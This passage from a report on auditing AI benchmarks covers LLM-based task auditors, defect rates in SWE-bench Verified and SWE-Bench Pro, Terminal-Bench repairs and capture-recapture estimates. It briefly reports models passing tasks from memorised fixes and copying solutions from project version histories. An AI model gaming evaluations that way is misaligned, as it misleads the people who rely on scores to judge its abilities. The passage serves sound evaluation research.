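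Checking a task mostly means comparing its parts in pairs. BenchGuard, the tool from Tu and colleagues, puts all the parts into one prompt and has a model go through them in a fixed order. The model works out what the instruction requires, then traces the reference solution line by line to see whether it meets those requirements and traces the grader to see whether it checks for them. Next, it looks for choices that an agent could not discover and for missing software or wrong file paths. Finally, it merges duplicate findings.

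Each finding has to cite the files, so that a person can verify it without repeating the audit. In one Terminal-Bench 2 task, for example, an agent must run Windows 3.11 in an emulator, a program that imitates an old computer, and let other programs send it key presses. The emulator offers many ways to do this, but the tests try only one, a connection at the path /tmp/qemu-monitor.sock, which is not in the instruction. Wang and colleagues' auditor cited the line in the tests that tries this connection and the line in the reference solution that creates it. It proposed either adding the path to the instruction or having the test look for any working connection, and a human reviewer agreed with the finding.

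The auditor also grades the severity of each problem. Auto Benchmark Audit bases the grade on how five hypothetical experienced developers would do if given only the instruction. A problem is major if no amount of expertise would reliably lead them to a solution that the tests accept, and minor if they could find one with some investigation. A task that is clear but very hard doesn't count as a problem. BenchGuard uses four levels of severity. It also has the model give each finding a confidence from 0 to 1, and drops findings below 0.3. Tu and colleagues warn that these numbers aren't calibrated, so findings with a confidence of 0.8 aren't necessarily right 80% of the time.

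Both tools can work from the files alone or also read recorded attempts by agents. A files-only audit can be done before anyone runs the task. Recorded attempts reveal problems that appear only when something runs, such as a changed website. Wang and colleagues audited eight benchmarks both ways. Reading the recorded attempts raised the share of tasks found to have a major problem by 8.5 percentage points on average. The files-only audit gave a major rating to only about half of the problems that the other audit rated major, but it was better at noticing answers that leak through the test files.

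How much records of agents' attempts help depends on how detailed they are. When Tu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the complete programs that agents had written for ScienceAgentBench, it found 10 of 12 known defects, up from 7 without them. For BixBench they had only short summaries of the attempts, and when they added these, the number of known defects that Claude Opus 4.6 found fell from 13 to 8 out of 24.

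### Defects that experts had and hadn't found

Tu and colleagues published the BenchGuard results in April 2026. ScienceAgentBench's creators confirmed 12 defects, including the wrong file name and the check for drug names. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 10 of the 12 from the files alone, and each of the other four found 7. These figures are useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how many defects the method misses, because the list of 12 came from the audit itself.

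BixBench offers a better test, since the experts who reviewed its 50 verified tasks hadn't seen BenchGuard's findings. Five models together matched 20 of the 24 defects (83.3%) that led the experts to revise tasks. The best model alone matched 13 (54.2%) and the weakest 8. All five missed one defect, an unclear use of the term "frequency ratio". Auditing the 50 tasks with all five models cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

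The 83.3% depends slightly on which AI model compares the findings with the experts' revisions. The model used for that figure counted 20 matches, while two others counted 19 and 17. The team checked the 20 by hand and found no wrong matches.

All five models also reported a problem that the expert reviewers had not raised: the reference program for one BixBench task drops two samples, but the instruction doesn't mention this step. The experts may have known a good scientific reason for dropping the samples, which would have made the gap in the instruction hard for them to see, as it was for the task's author.

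COBA, the auditing pipeline in *AgentSuite*, is the system most similar to BenchGuard. According to Tu and colleagues, COBA sorts problems into types and filters out flawed tasks, while BenchGuard traces a mismatch to a particular part of the task and proposes a repair. Filtering is enough for builders with tasks to spare, but those who write tasks by hand need to know what to change.

### An audit of 168 benchmarks

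Auto Benchmark Audit followed in May 2026, on a much larger scale. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 audit the files of 34,285 tasks. The tasks came from benchmarks that AI companies cite when they release models and from benchmarks accepted at a major 2025 conference. Claude flagged a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor problems in another 15.1%. An audit cost roughly $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

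| Field | Tasks audited | Share with a reported major problem |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Images and text | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Search and retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |

Mathematics has the lowest rate of flagged tasks, probably because most answers are numbers that a program can compare. The high rates come partly from individual benchmarks in which almost every task was flagged. Among the safety benchmarks, the auditor reported major problems in 197 of 200 tasks from BenchmarkCards and 115 of 116 from PrefCleanBench. When tasks share a grader or a template, one real fault or one mistake by the auditor can produce hundreds of flags, so the 25.7% figure is a poor guide to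 any particular benchmark.

People reviewed a sample of the findings. They fully agreed with 73% of 56 major findings and at least partly agreed with 91%. For example, they confirmed that the answer key was wrong about a painting of the Annunciation by Fra Angelico, which he made for a convent, not a royal palace. They fully agreed with 92% of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor had also read recorded attempts.

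If 73% to 91% of all the major findings were right, between 19% and 23% of tasks would have a real major problem, plus any the auditor missed. But the 56 findings came from 12 well-known benchmarks. None of these were in the medical or safety group, where the auditor reported the most findings, so nobody knows whether the rate holds there.

### Why measured precision is a lower bound

Researchers usually judge an auditor by comparing its findings with a list of known defects. *Recall* is the share of listed defects that the auditor found, and *precision* is the share of its findings that are real. A finding that isn't on the list counts as a mistake, even if it is a real defect that nobody had noticed. If the list is incomplete and the findings are matched to it correctly, true precision can therefore be higher than the measured figure, but not lower.

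Wang and colleagues compared their AI auditor's findings with repairs that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had made to a number of tasks without seeing the audit. They identified 21 separate defects from those repairs. Using recorded attempts at the tasks, the auditor matched 14 of the defects exactly (67% recall) and another 3 partially. It made 24 findings in total, so its precision was 58%, counting only exact matches.

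The auditor had also reported major problems in seven tasks that the maintainers hadn't touched. Reviewers checked all 11 findings on those tasks and fully agreed with eight. The auditor's 35 findings would have a precision of 14/35 = 40% when measured against the maintainers' list alone. Adding the eight newly confirmed defects to that list raises the precision to 22/35 = 63%.

Recall has no such guarantee. A list of known defects contains only those that somebody noticed, and these are probably easier for a model to find too. An auditor that finds two thirds of the known defects may therefore find a smaller share of all defects in the benchmark.

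### What happens to scores without the flagged tasks

Wang and colleagues recalculated public leaderboards after removing every task with a major or minor flag. The average score rose by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2. When they removed only the tasks with major flags, SWE-bench Verified scores rose by about five points.

As with the faulty τ-bench tasks, the rise alone doesn't show that the flags are right. For these recalculations the auditor had also read recorded attempts, so it might have flagged tasks just because agents failed them. Wang and colleagues checked this and found that on most benchmarks, the agent had passed a fair number of the tasks with major flags.

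Many of the removed tasks were probably solvable, too. Judging from the scores, about 392 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks remained. The leading system's score rose from 79.2% to 90.8%, so it had solved about 40 of the roughly 108 tasks that were dropped. Some of those passes may be lucky guesses at an unstated requirement, but builders who delete every flagged task will lose usable ones.

Changes in rank would matter more to readers of a leaderboard. When the flagged tasks were removed from SWE-bench Verified, the top three systems kept their places, while one lower down rose eight places and another fell eight. But only about three tasks then separated fourth place from fifteenth. Differences that small are weak evidence of which system is better, with or without the flagged tasks.

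### Writing a rival solution and running the tests

The audits described so far produce an opinion that a person must accept or reject. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added a step that replaces part of that opinion with a test. The paper audited SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 tasks for training coding agents that draws on GitHub issues, as SWE-bench does. During training, a model earns a reward when its patch passes the task's tests, so a test that rejects correct work teaches the model the wrong thing.

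The audit looks at *assertions*, the single checks inside a test, such as whether an error message equals a certain text:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol separately read every assertion that the fix is supposed to satisfy and judge whether it could reject a correct patch. They see the issue, the tests, the reference solution and the surrounding code, but not how often models pass the task.
2. If neither model objects, the task is cleared without a run.
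3. If either objects, a coding agent based on each model writes an alternative patch. It follows the issue but differs from the reference solution in the disputed detail. The agent then runs the tests on it.
4. If the two models disagree or are unsure, each reviews the other's patch and they debate the case.
5. The task counts as faulty if a disputed assertion rejects an alternative patch that the model behind it considers a reasonable reading of the issue.

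This procedure flagged 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) as having a test that rejects a valid patch. Both models upheld the verdict for 963 of them, and only one model did for the other 128. In 810 cases, the two models' separately written patches failed the same test. In step 4, the models reviewed each other's work on 374 tasks and cleared 171 of them.

One of the faulty tasks concerns moto, a program that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. According to the issue, removing a permission that doesn't exist causes no error. The issue includes the type of error that should appear, but the test also requires the message "No policy is associated with the given resource", which isn't in the issue. Both alternative patches produced the right type of error but failed because their messages were different.

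Running the tests gives stronger evidence of a flawed test than a model's opinion does. The statement "this test may reject correct patches" claims both that the test rejects a certain patch and that the patch is correct. A run settles whether the test rejects the patch, and if the patch passes, it shows that the model misread the test. Deciding whether the patch is correct still takes judgment, but anyone can read, run and dispute that particular patch. For the task with the customer records, an agent would write a script that sorts by name, and the grader would reject its file. The only remaining question would be whether sorting by name is a reasonable response to "Sort the records".

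The run also helps rule out alternative patches that fail because they are bad. In the SWE-Gym audit, 98.3% of the patches passed all the older tests of the program's existing features, and 92.1% also passed every new test that had no disputed assertion. Most therefore differ little from an accepted fix except in the disputed detail.

To check the verdicts further, two members of Zhang's team judged 45 disputed assertions and 30 undisputed ones without knowing which were which. Both found that the issue and the code leave the required detail open for 33 of the 45 disputed assertions. One found the same for 3 of the 30 undisputed assertions, and the other for 1. The team also put 79 randomly chosen cleared tasks through steps 3 and 4, and 2 were judged faulty by at least one model.

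The repairs provide further evidence. To repair a task, a model adds the missing requirement to the instruction. The new version must then pass checks for leaked answers and the whole audit again. Only 184 of 588 repair attempts passed. On repaired tasks, a small model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts than before, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. With the error message added to the instruction, it passed the moto task in seven of eight attempts, up from zero. Some of the increase may come from the added text acting as a hint. In one repaired task, the added text also tells the agent where in the code the fix belongs.

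In the audit's sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that the small model never passed in eight pilot attempts had a test that rejects correct patches and that the team couldn't repair. Among tasks the model passed sometimes, the share was 20%. So in this collection, a task that the model never passed was usually broken.

Running code can also expose loose graders. The team had both models examine 1,854 different patches that had passed the tests. It counted a patch as wrong only if both models flagged it and a short program proved that it had broken something. The program had to give the same output with the original code and with the reference solution, but a different output with the patch. By this strict rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong. Both models flagged another 172 patches, but no program proved that those had broken anything.

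Finally, the team trained the small model on 512 audited tasks and, separately, on 512 unaudited tasks of similar difficulty. Averaged over three training runs each, the model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher than the one trained on unaudited tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark. The two groups' scores overlapped on both benchmarks. The result is consistent with the audit having removed bad tasks, but a larger experiment would be more convincing.

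The extra work costs at least $1.30 per task and may not always be necessary, since Claude's initial verdict matched the final one on 91% of tasks and GPT's on 95%. But these rates are inflated, because when neither model objected, their initial verdict became the final one.

### Reviewing agents that attempt the task

An auditor can also find defects by trying to do the task. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 tasks from professional work, written by more than 50 experts. Each task has five levels that an agent must pass in order. Before any person reviews a draft, an agent checks it against criteria that experts have refined over several rounds. The agent checks whether the input files are authentic, whether anything gives away the answer and whether the grading criteria can be verified.

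The agent then switches roles and works through the whole task, using the same interface as the agents that the exam will test. This can reveal problems that are easy to overlook when reading the task, such as a missing file or an application that doesn't respond. The agent then gives a verdict from "Reject" to "Strong Accept" and suggests revisions. Only drafts rated "Accept" or higher go on to two randomly chosen human reviewers, who must both approve.

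A reviewing agent's attempt at a task tests the environment well but the instruction less well, because an agent that has read the grading criteria already knows what the author wanted. Builders who want to find ambiguities should start a fresh agent without access to the criteria. The *Continual Learning Exam* also uses the attempt to confirm that a task is hard enough, so the attempt is partly a difficulty filter and carries the same risk of favouring defective tasks.

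### False alarms

The five BenchGuard models made 383 findings on the 50 BixBench tasks, counting repeats. Of these, 272 matched none of the experts' revisions, even partly. Tu and colleagues reviewed all 272 and judged 24 to be strong, meaning that two parts of the task contradict each other in a way that changes the answer. The 24 findings covered only five tasks, because several models had reported the same problems. In one task, the grader strips the minus sign from answers. The other 248 findings, 65% of the original 383, included complaints about graders with no demonstrated effect on the score, objections to defensible scientific choices, and requests for details that the environment already supplies.

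The team replies that sorting the findings took less than an hour, because a reader can dismiss most of them by glancing at the cited evidence. That is manageable for a benchmark of 50 tasks, but at the same pace 34,285 tasks would take nearly 700 hours. Wang and colleagues had people check only about 120 findings from their audit.

Some false alarms are also hard to recognise. In a task from Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use, an agent has to list official sources for 20 AI models. The auditor noticed that one accepted link leads to a private user's copy of a model. It cited the exact lines and concluded that an agent following the instructions could not pass. The human reviewer disagreed, although the finding looks persuasive.

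Builders can reduce false alarms by acting only when several models report the same defect, but they then miss more real defects, as they do with human reviewers. Of the 24 defects in BixBench, 20 were reported by at least one model, 15 by at least two, and 11 by at least three. On a small benchmark, dismissing a false alarm takes so little work that it makes more sense to read every report.

### Errors shared with the models under test

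Models often make the same mistakes, so a model auditing a benchmark may accept a wrong answer key, and models that share the error would then score higher. The risk is greatest when related models build, audit and take a benchmark. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used models from four companies, including GPT-5.4, to construct the tasks in *SafePyramid*, which tests how well models apply written safety policies. GPT-5.5 then got the best score. It may be the strongest model, and the team had experts review the benchmark twice, but the score alone can't rule out an advantage from being related to GPT-5.4.

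Using several model families helps to some extent. In the SWE-Gym audit, the two models largely agreed on which tasks had a suspicious assertion, with a kappa of 0.80. On whether passing patches were wrong, kappa was only 0.50, with GPT marking 1,088 of them incorrect and Claude 705. Even where the models agree, they may be making the same mistake. Running a test corrects a shared misreading of what it does, because the result doesn't depend on either model's judgment. It can't reveal a requirement that both models miss, since neither would write a patch to test it. Blind attempts by people are a better check for missed requirements.

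### Who decides what counts as a fair test

Even in the SWE-Gym audit, models decide whether an alternative patch is reasonable. For most of the verdicts that both models upheld, each had judged only its own patch. A model that accepts its own reading of a task too easily will call a fair test unfair. The blind check by two people suggests that this happens. Both people agreed with the models on all 8 disputed assertions from tasks that the small model never passed, but on only 25 of 37 (68%) from tasks that it sometimes passed.

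Some cases have no clear answer, and experienced programmers could disagree about them too. In one, a user reports that a medical-imaging library adds an unwanted dimension to an array that holds a single number. The user traces the problem to a particular function and demonstrates it with the plain number 2. The test also checks a plain number. One model argued that a patch that fixes only arrays is valid because the issue is about arrays. The other replied that such a patch leaves the problem unsolved because the user had identified the cause and shown it on a plain number.

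Zhang and colleagues publish every verdict with the patches and test results, so others can contest it, and they mark the verdicts that only one model upheld. They intend the audited tasks for training and for research on faulty rewards. A training set can usually lose some fair tasks without much harm, but removing a task from a benchmark changes what the score measures, so a person should decide the disputed cases there. Given the patch and the failed test, that person doesn't have to search for the defect, only judge whether the patch does what the instruction asks.

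## How many defects remain after release, and how can they be estimated?

Every round of checking misses some defects, so a released benchmark still contains some that a later audit may find. Auditors usually start with the tasks that models fail, where defects are concentrated, so the share they find defective is much higher than the defect rate of the whole benchmark. To estimate that overall rate, they need a random sample of tasks or two independent reviews they can compare.

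### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Three developers had checked each task in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. By early 2026 the best scores were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

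| Defect | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on an implementation detail that the issue doesn't give | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

OpenAI illustrates the most common defect with a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a project's structure. A user reported that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a helper function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the user's report. The tests begin by importing that function, so an agent that makes the diagrams show type hints correctly still fails if its code has no function with that name.

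The example of tests that check too much comes from sympy, a mathematics library. One of its functions finds numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder when divided by *p*, and a user reported that it sometimes misses the answer 0. The developers fixed this in the same code change as two other reported problems. The SWE-bench task uses only the report about the missing 0 as its instruction, but its tests cover all three fixes. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing 0 but failed the tests for the other two problems.

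The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which o3 often failed, and not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. The audit found defects in 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%. If the engineers' judgments were right, that is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't examine the other 362 tasks in this audit. o3 solved those reliably, so few can be impossible, but some may have graders that accept wrong solutions.

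An earlier estimate was much lower. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) concluded that probably between 5% and 10% of the benchmark's tasks were invalid. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave about 6% of the benchmark, and applying it also to tasks that only one or two systems had solved gave 10%.

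They had fewer reviewers than OpenAI, which may explain part of the gap. Their method also assumes that tasks most systems pass are sound. This assumption fails if the systems pass a defective task because they had prior access to the answer.

### Passing a nearly impossible task from memory

OpenAI noticed that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. One comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its tests require a new parameter called edit_only that isn't explicitly specified in the issue. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that a parameter of that name had appeared in Django around version 4.1, and the model used this to predict what the hidden tests would check.

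Models learn from public text and code, including the projects that SWE-bench tasks come from. A model trained on the release notes or the developers' fix can supply a detail that nobody could work out from the instruction. The defect then favours models that have memorised the fix over those that have to solve the problem, instead of lowering every model's score equally.

The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them without remembering the answer, because an agent can sometimes guess a sensible name. To look for wider exposure, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the developers' fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID.

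These results show that the models had seen some of the material, but they don't measure how many points this added to the models' scores. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with longer programming tasks.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The recommendation lasted five months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined those 286:

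- AI agents studied each task several times with access to its code, where they could run the tests and check whether a missing detail was discoverable. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

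The engineers formed their own judgment from the instruction, tests and reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. This was sensible, because an AI-written explanation of why a task is broken could easily persuade a reviewer. However, the filter had already flagged every task they saw. If OpenAI had mixed in 50 unflagged tasks without identifying them, the engineers' verdicts would also have helped estimate how many defects the filter missed.

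The filter probably missed loose graders in particular, since it relied partly on records of failed attempts. The engineers most often chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the figure from the agent review was 4.1%. *swe bench pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post from the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, describes a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks. Many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task is to let forum users register without an e-mail address, but both of its tests supply one.

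The same post describes a task whose tests require a wrong answer. The program flipt has an operator that should be true when a value is *not* in a list. The developers first wrote it to do the opposite and later corrected it, but the benchmark kept the tests from the first version. For example, the number 3 isn't in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, yet the tests expect the operator to return false, so an agent that implements it correctly fails.

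Scale AI doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the July audit. According to the news on its *SWE-Bench Pro* project page, it had already removed some faulty tests in February, including outdated ones that passed only if the year was 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong post had audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter says a report to the project's repository got no answer.

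### Repairing Terminal-Bench 2

The Terminal-Bench team repaired its benchmark. The proposed repairs covered 22 tasks when Wang and colleagues compared their AI audit with them, and 28 of the 89 tasks, or 31%, by the time the team released version 2.1 on 6 May (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces these repairs to three sources. A corrected version of the benchmark published by the company Z.ai contributed to 11, public reports from other users led to five, and an audit by AI agents and maintainers added 14, with two tasks counted twice. Users, including Z.ai, had therefore found about half of the faulty tasks.

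In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instruction and the tests disagreed. One task asks the agent to speed up a database query, but its tests also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the repaired instruction now states. In eight tasks, the limits on time, memory or other resources were too tight, so the maintainers raised them to at least one and a half times what the reference solution and the tests need.

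In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the release. (Some tasks had more than one kind of defect.) No check before release could have caught these changes. The residual defect rate can therefore rise while the benchmark's own files stay the same, so any estimate of it needs a date.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. A straight line fitted to the results is:

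new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

An agent that scored 50% on version 2.0 would therefore be expected to score about 54% on version 2.1. Individual changes varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 with the agent program Claude Code gained 12.1 points and rose three places, while the two weakest agents lost a little. The order of the agents stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 means an identical order).

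Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Agents passed each of the five at most 15% of the time before the repair and more than half the time afterwards. The old tests had often rejected their correct solutions. After the repairs, agents had solved every task at least once, which is good evidence that the tasks are solvable but little evidence about whether the graders accept wrong solutions.

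### Version numbers and old scores

Once a task changes, scores from before and after the change are no longer directly comparable. For later releases, Terminal-Bench adopted a rule for version numbers with three parts, such as 4.0.0. The part that changes tells users what to do with old results:

| Part that changes | What the maintainers changed | Old results | In the task with the customer records |
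|---|---|---|---|
| First | The instruction, environment, resources or set of tasks | Run the agents again | Adding "by joining date, newest first" to the instruction |
| Second | The grader | Grade the saved attempts again | Accepting any reasonable order |
| Third | Documentation and other details that don't affect agents or grading | Keep them | Correcting a typing mistake in the task's notes |

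This rule required new runs for version 4.0. The team fixed 19 tasks, removed eight and gave every task the same eight-hour limit.

The organisation running a benchmark can also change the score without changing the tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes its own results on SWE-bench Verified. According to the log in its *SWE-bench Verified*, the group upgraded its agent program, environments and token limits in February 2026, and performance improved significantly. It retested the most important models and now leaves the older results out of its main graph.

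### Estimating the rate from a random sample

The simplest way to estimate how many defects remain is to pick released tasks at random and review them thoroughly. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran did this for ListQA, a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists. They audited 481 of the 9,045 questions, drawn from every category and both question types, and found errors in 8, for an estimated error rate of 1.7%.

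Another sample of 481 might have contained 5 errors or 12. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran therefore give a 95% Wilson interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the sample:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the error rate in the sample, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.0166 and *n* = 481, the interval runs from 0.8% to 3.2%. This corresponds to roughly 70 to 290 questions with errors in the full benchmark, with a best estimate of 150.

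Smaller samples give wider ranges for the defect rate. If 10 of 100 sampled tasks are defective, the 95% confidence interval is 5.5% to 17.4%. If 40 of 400 are defective, it is 7.4% to 13.3%. If a review of 100 tasks finds no defects, the true rate could still be about 3%.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for defects that the reviewers missed. The ListQA auditors relied on the same Wikipedia tables as the annotators, so they also missed mistakes in the tables.

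Builders can estimate how many defects a targeted audit missed by reviewing a random sample of the tasks it didn't cover. OpenAI found 82 defective tasks among the 138 that o3 often failed. Suppose it had also reviewed 100 random tasks from the other 362 and found 5 defective. That would suggest about 18 defective tasks among the 362, for a total of about 100, or 20% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

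**Correcting for the auditor's mistakes.** An AI auditor can examine every task, but the share it flags isn't the defect rate, because it misses some defects and raises false alarms. *SALUS* (2026), a system of AI agents that audits benchmarks of database questions, uses a standard correction. People label a random sample of tasks by hand, which reveals what share of defective tasks the auditor flags (*T*) and what share of sound tasks it flags by mistake (*F*). If *e* is the true defect rate:

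share flagged = *T* × *e* + *F* × (1 − *e*), so *e* = (share flagged − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

If an auditor flags 17% of all tasks, and is known to flag 80% of defective tasks and 10% of sound ones, the true defect rate is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 10%. Using labelled samples of 200 tasks, *SALUS* estimates that 37% of the questions in a November 2025 update of BIRD contain errors (interval 30% to 43%), even though BIRD's builders had already reviewed that update. For Spider, a similar benchmark, the estimate is 27% (interval 21% to 33%).

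The hand-labelled sample has to include tasks that the auditor didn't flag, because these may have defects too. Buchanan and colleagues tried their AI audit on 34 random tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection taken from 29 benchmarks, and people then reviewed all 34. The reviewers confirmed 12 of the 14 tasks that the audit had flagged. Among the other 20, they found defects that it had missed, including a wrong reference answer, a grader that gave inconsistent results and a question with two plausible answers.

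### Estimating unseen defects from two reviews

Capture-recapture estimates how many defects nobody has found. It comes from ecology, where researchers catch some fish, mark and release them, then count the marked fish in a second catch. Software engineers have long used it for inspections, treating each inspector's list of defects as one catch.

Suppose two people independently review a whole benchmark. Reviewer A finds 30 defects, reviewer B finds 40, and 20 are on both lists:

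| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 20 | 10 |
| A missed it | 20 | ? |

Of the 30 defects that A found, B also found 20, or two thirds. If B finds two thirds of all defects, B's 40 must be two thirds of the total, which is therefore about 60. The general formula is:

total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (30 × 40) / 20 = 60

The reviewers have found 30 + 40 − 20 = 50 different defects between them, so about 10 remain unseen.

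This figure is rough. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derive the exact average and standard deviation of the number missed. Their basic formula gives 13 unseen defects with a standard deviation of 7. It assumes that each searcher stops after a set number of finds, and the estimate is slightly lower if both look for everything. Either way, 5 or 20 unseen defects would be unsurprising. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says that software inspections need at least four inspectors for suitable estimates.

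The method depends on several conditions, and benchmark reviews can easily violate all of them.

The two reviews must be independent. If B reads A's list first, or if both reviewers are AI models that overlook the same things, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. If A specialises in finding vague instructions and B in finding loose graders, they will have few findings in common and the estimate will be far too high.

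The formula also assumes that all defects are about equally easy to find. Suppose a benchmark has 100 defects, of which 40 are obvious and 60 are subtle. Two reviewers work independently, and each finds an obvious defect 75% of the time and a subtle one 10% of the time. Each will find about 36 defects, and about 23 will be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 56, which implies that only 7 remain unseen, when the true number is 51. The overlap consists almost entirely of obvious defects, so it provides very little information about the subtle ones. This is probably the most serious problem with using the formula on benchmarks, because a missing file is far easier to notice than an unstated assumption.

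False alarms have to be removed from the lists before the formula is used. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) considers the simplest case, in which one list is complete and correct. If only half of the findings on the other list are real, the estimate is twice the true number. In the example with 30 and 40 findings, if 10 of B's findings were false alarms that A didn't share, removing them would lower the estimate from 60 to 45.

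Finally, the set of defects must stay the same between the reviews. *From Blackbirds to Black Holes* (2017) calls such a set a closed population. If a website changes after A has finished, B may find a defect that didn't exist when A looked.

The estimate for Terminal-Bench 2 is sensitive to which findings are counted. The maintainers' proposed repairs contained 21 defects and Wang and colleagues' auditor had 22 confirmed findings, with 14 in common. The formula gives 21 × 22 / 14 = 33 defects, including 4 that neither had found. But the auditor also reported ten findings on the repaired tasks that didn't exactly match any of the maintainers' defects. If all ten are real and separate defects, the estimated total rises to 48 and the number neither had found rises to 9. Obvious defects were probably easier for both to find, so even 9 could be too low.

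In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the agents and the engineers both examined only the 286 flagged tasks. Comparing their lists by capture-recapture could therefore at best suggest how many defects remain among those tasks, not among the other 445.

With only two reviews, the estimate is most useful as a warning. If two careful reviewers have few findings in common, many defects probably remain, unless the reviewers were looking for different kinds of defects. If they find nearly the same defects, the benchmark could have few others, or both reviewers could have found only the ones that are easy to spot.

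### How remaining defects change scores

A task that rejects every attempt lowers the highest score an agent can get, while one that accepts every attempt gives points for nothing. Suppose that the grader rejects every attempt on a share *r* of the tasks and accepts every attempt on a share *a*, and that an agent would succeed on a share *s* of sound tasks. Its score is:

score = *a* + (1 − *r* − *a*) × *s*

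If 10% of tasks always fail and 5% always pass:

| Success on sound tasks | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 80% | 73% |
| 100% | 90% |

These defects make weak agents look slightly better than they are and strong agents look worse. They also reduce the gap between agents, so a true difference of 10 points appears as 8.5. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, most agents' scores rose and the two weakest agents' scores fell, which fits this pattern. Some of the repairs closed loopholes in the tests. Buchanan and colleagues point out that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little to help weak agents.

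When an agent scores near the top of the range, most of its failures come from defective tasks. In the example, an agent that succeeds on 95% of sound tasks fails 14.25% of the benchmark, and 10 of those 14.25 points come from tasks that reject every attempt. If the 82 defective tasks in SWE-bench Verified rejected every attempt, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which would have left less than three points for real progress. In practice, scores can exceed this limit because models pass some of the defective tasks by guessing or from memory.

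SWE-Bench Pro's scores are well above its apparent cap. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. The engineers considered only 482 tasks sound, so even if the best model passed all of those, it also passed at least 105 that they judged broken. Weak tests were the main problem in about 69 tasks, so they can't account for all 105. By the agent review's figures, the model passed at least 56 broken tasks, and weak tests account for about 30.

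Some of the other tasks may be less broken than the reviewers thought. The models may also have guessed the hidden requirements or found the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. A score of 80.3% could therefore overstate or understate what the model can do, and it isn't possible to tell which without results for each task.

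### What a benchmark report should disclose

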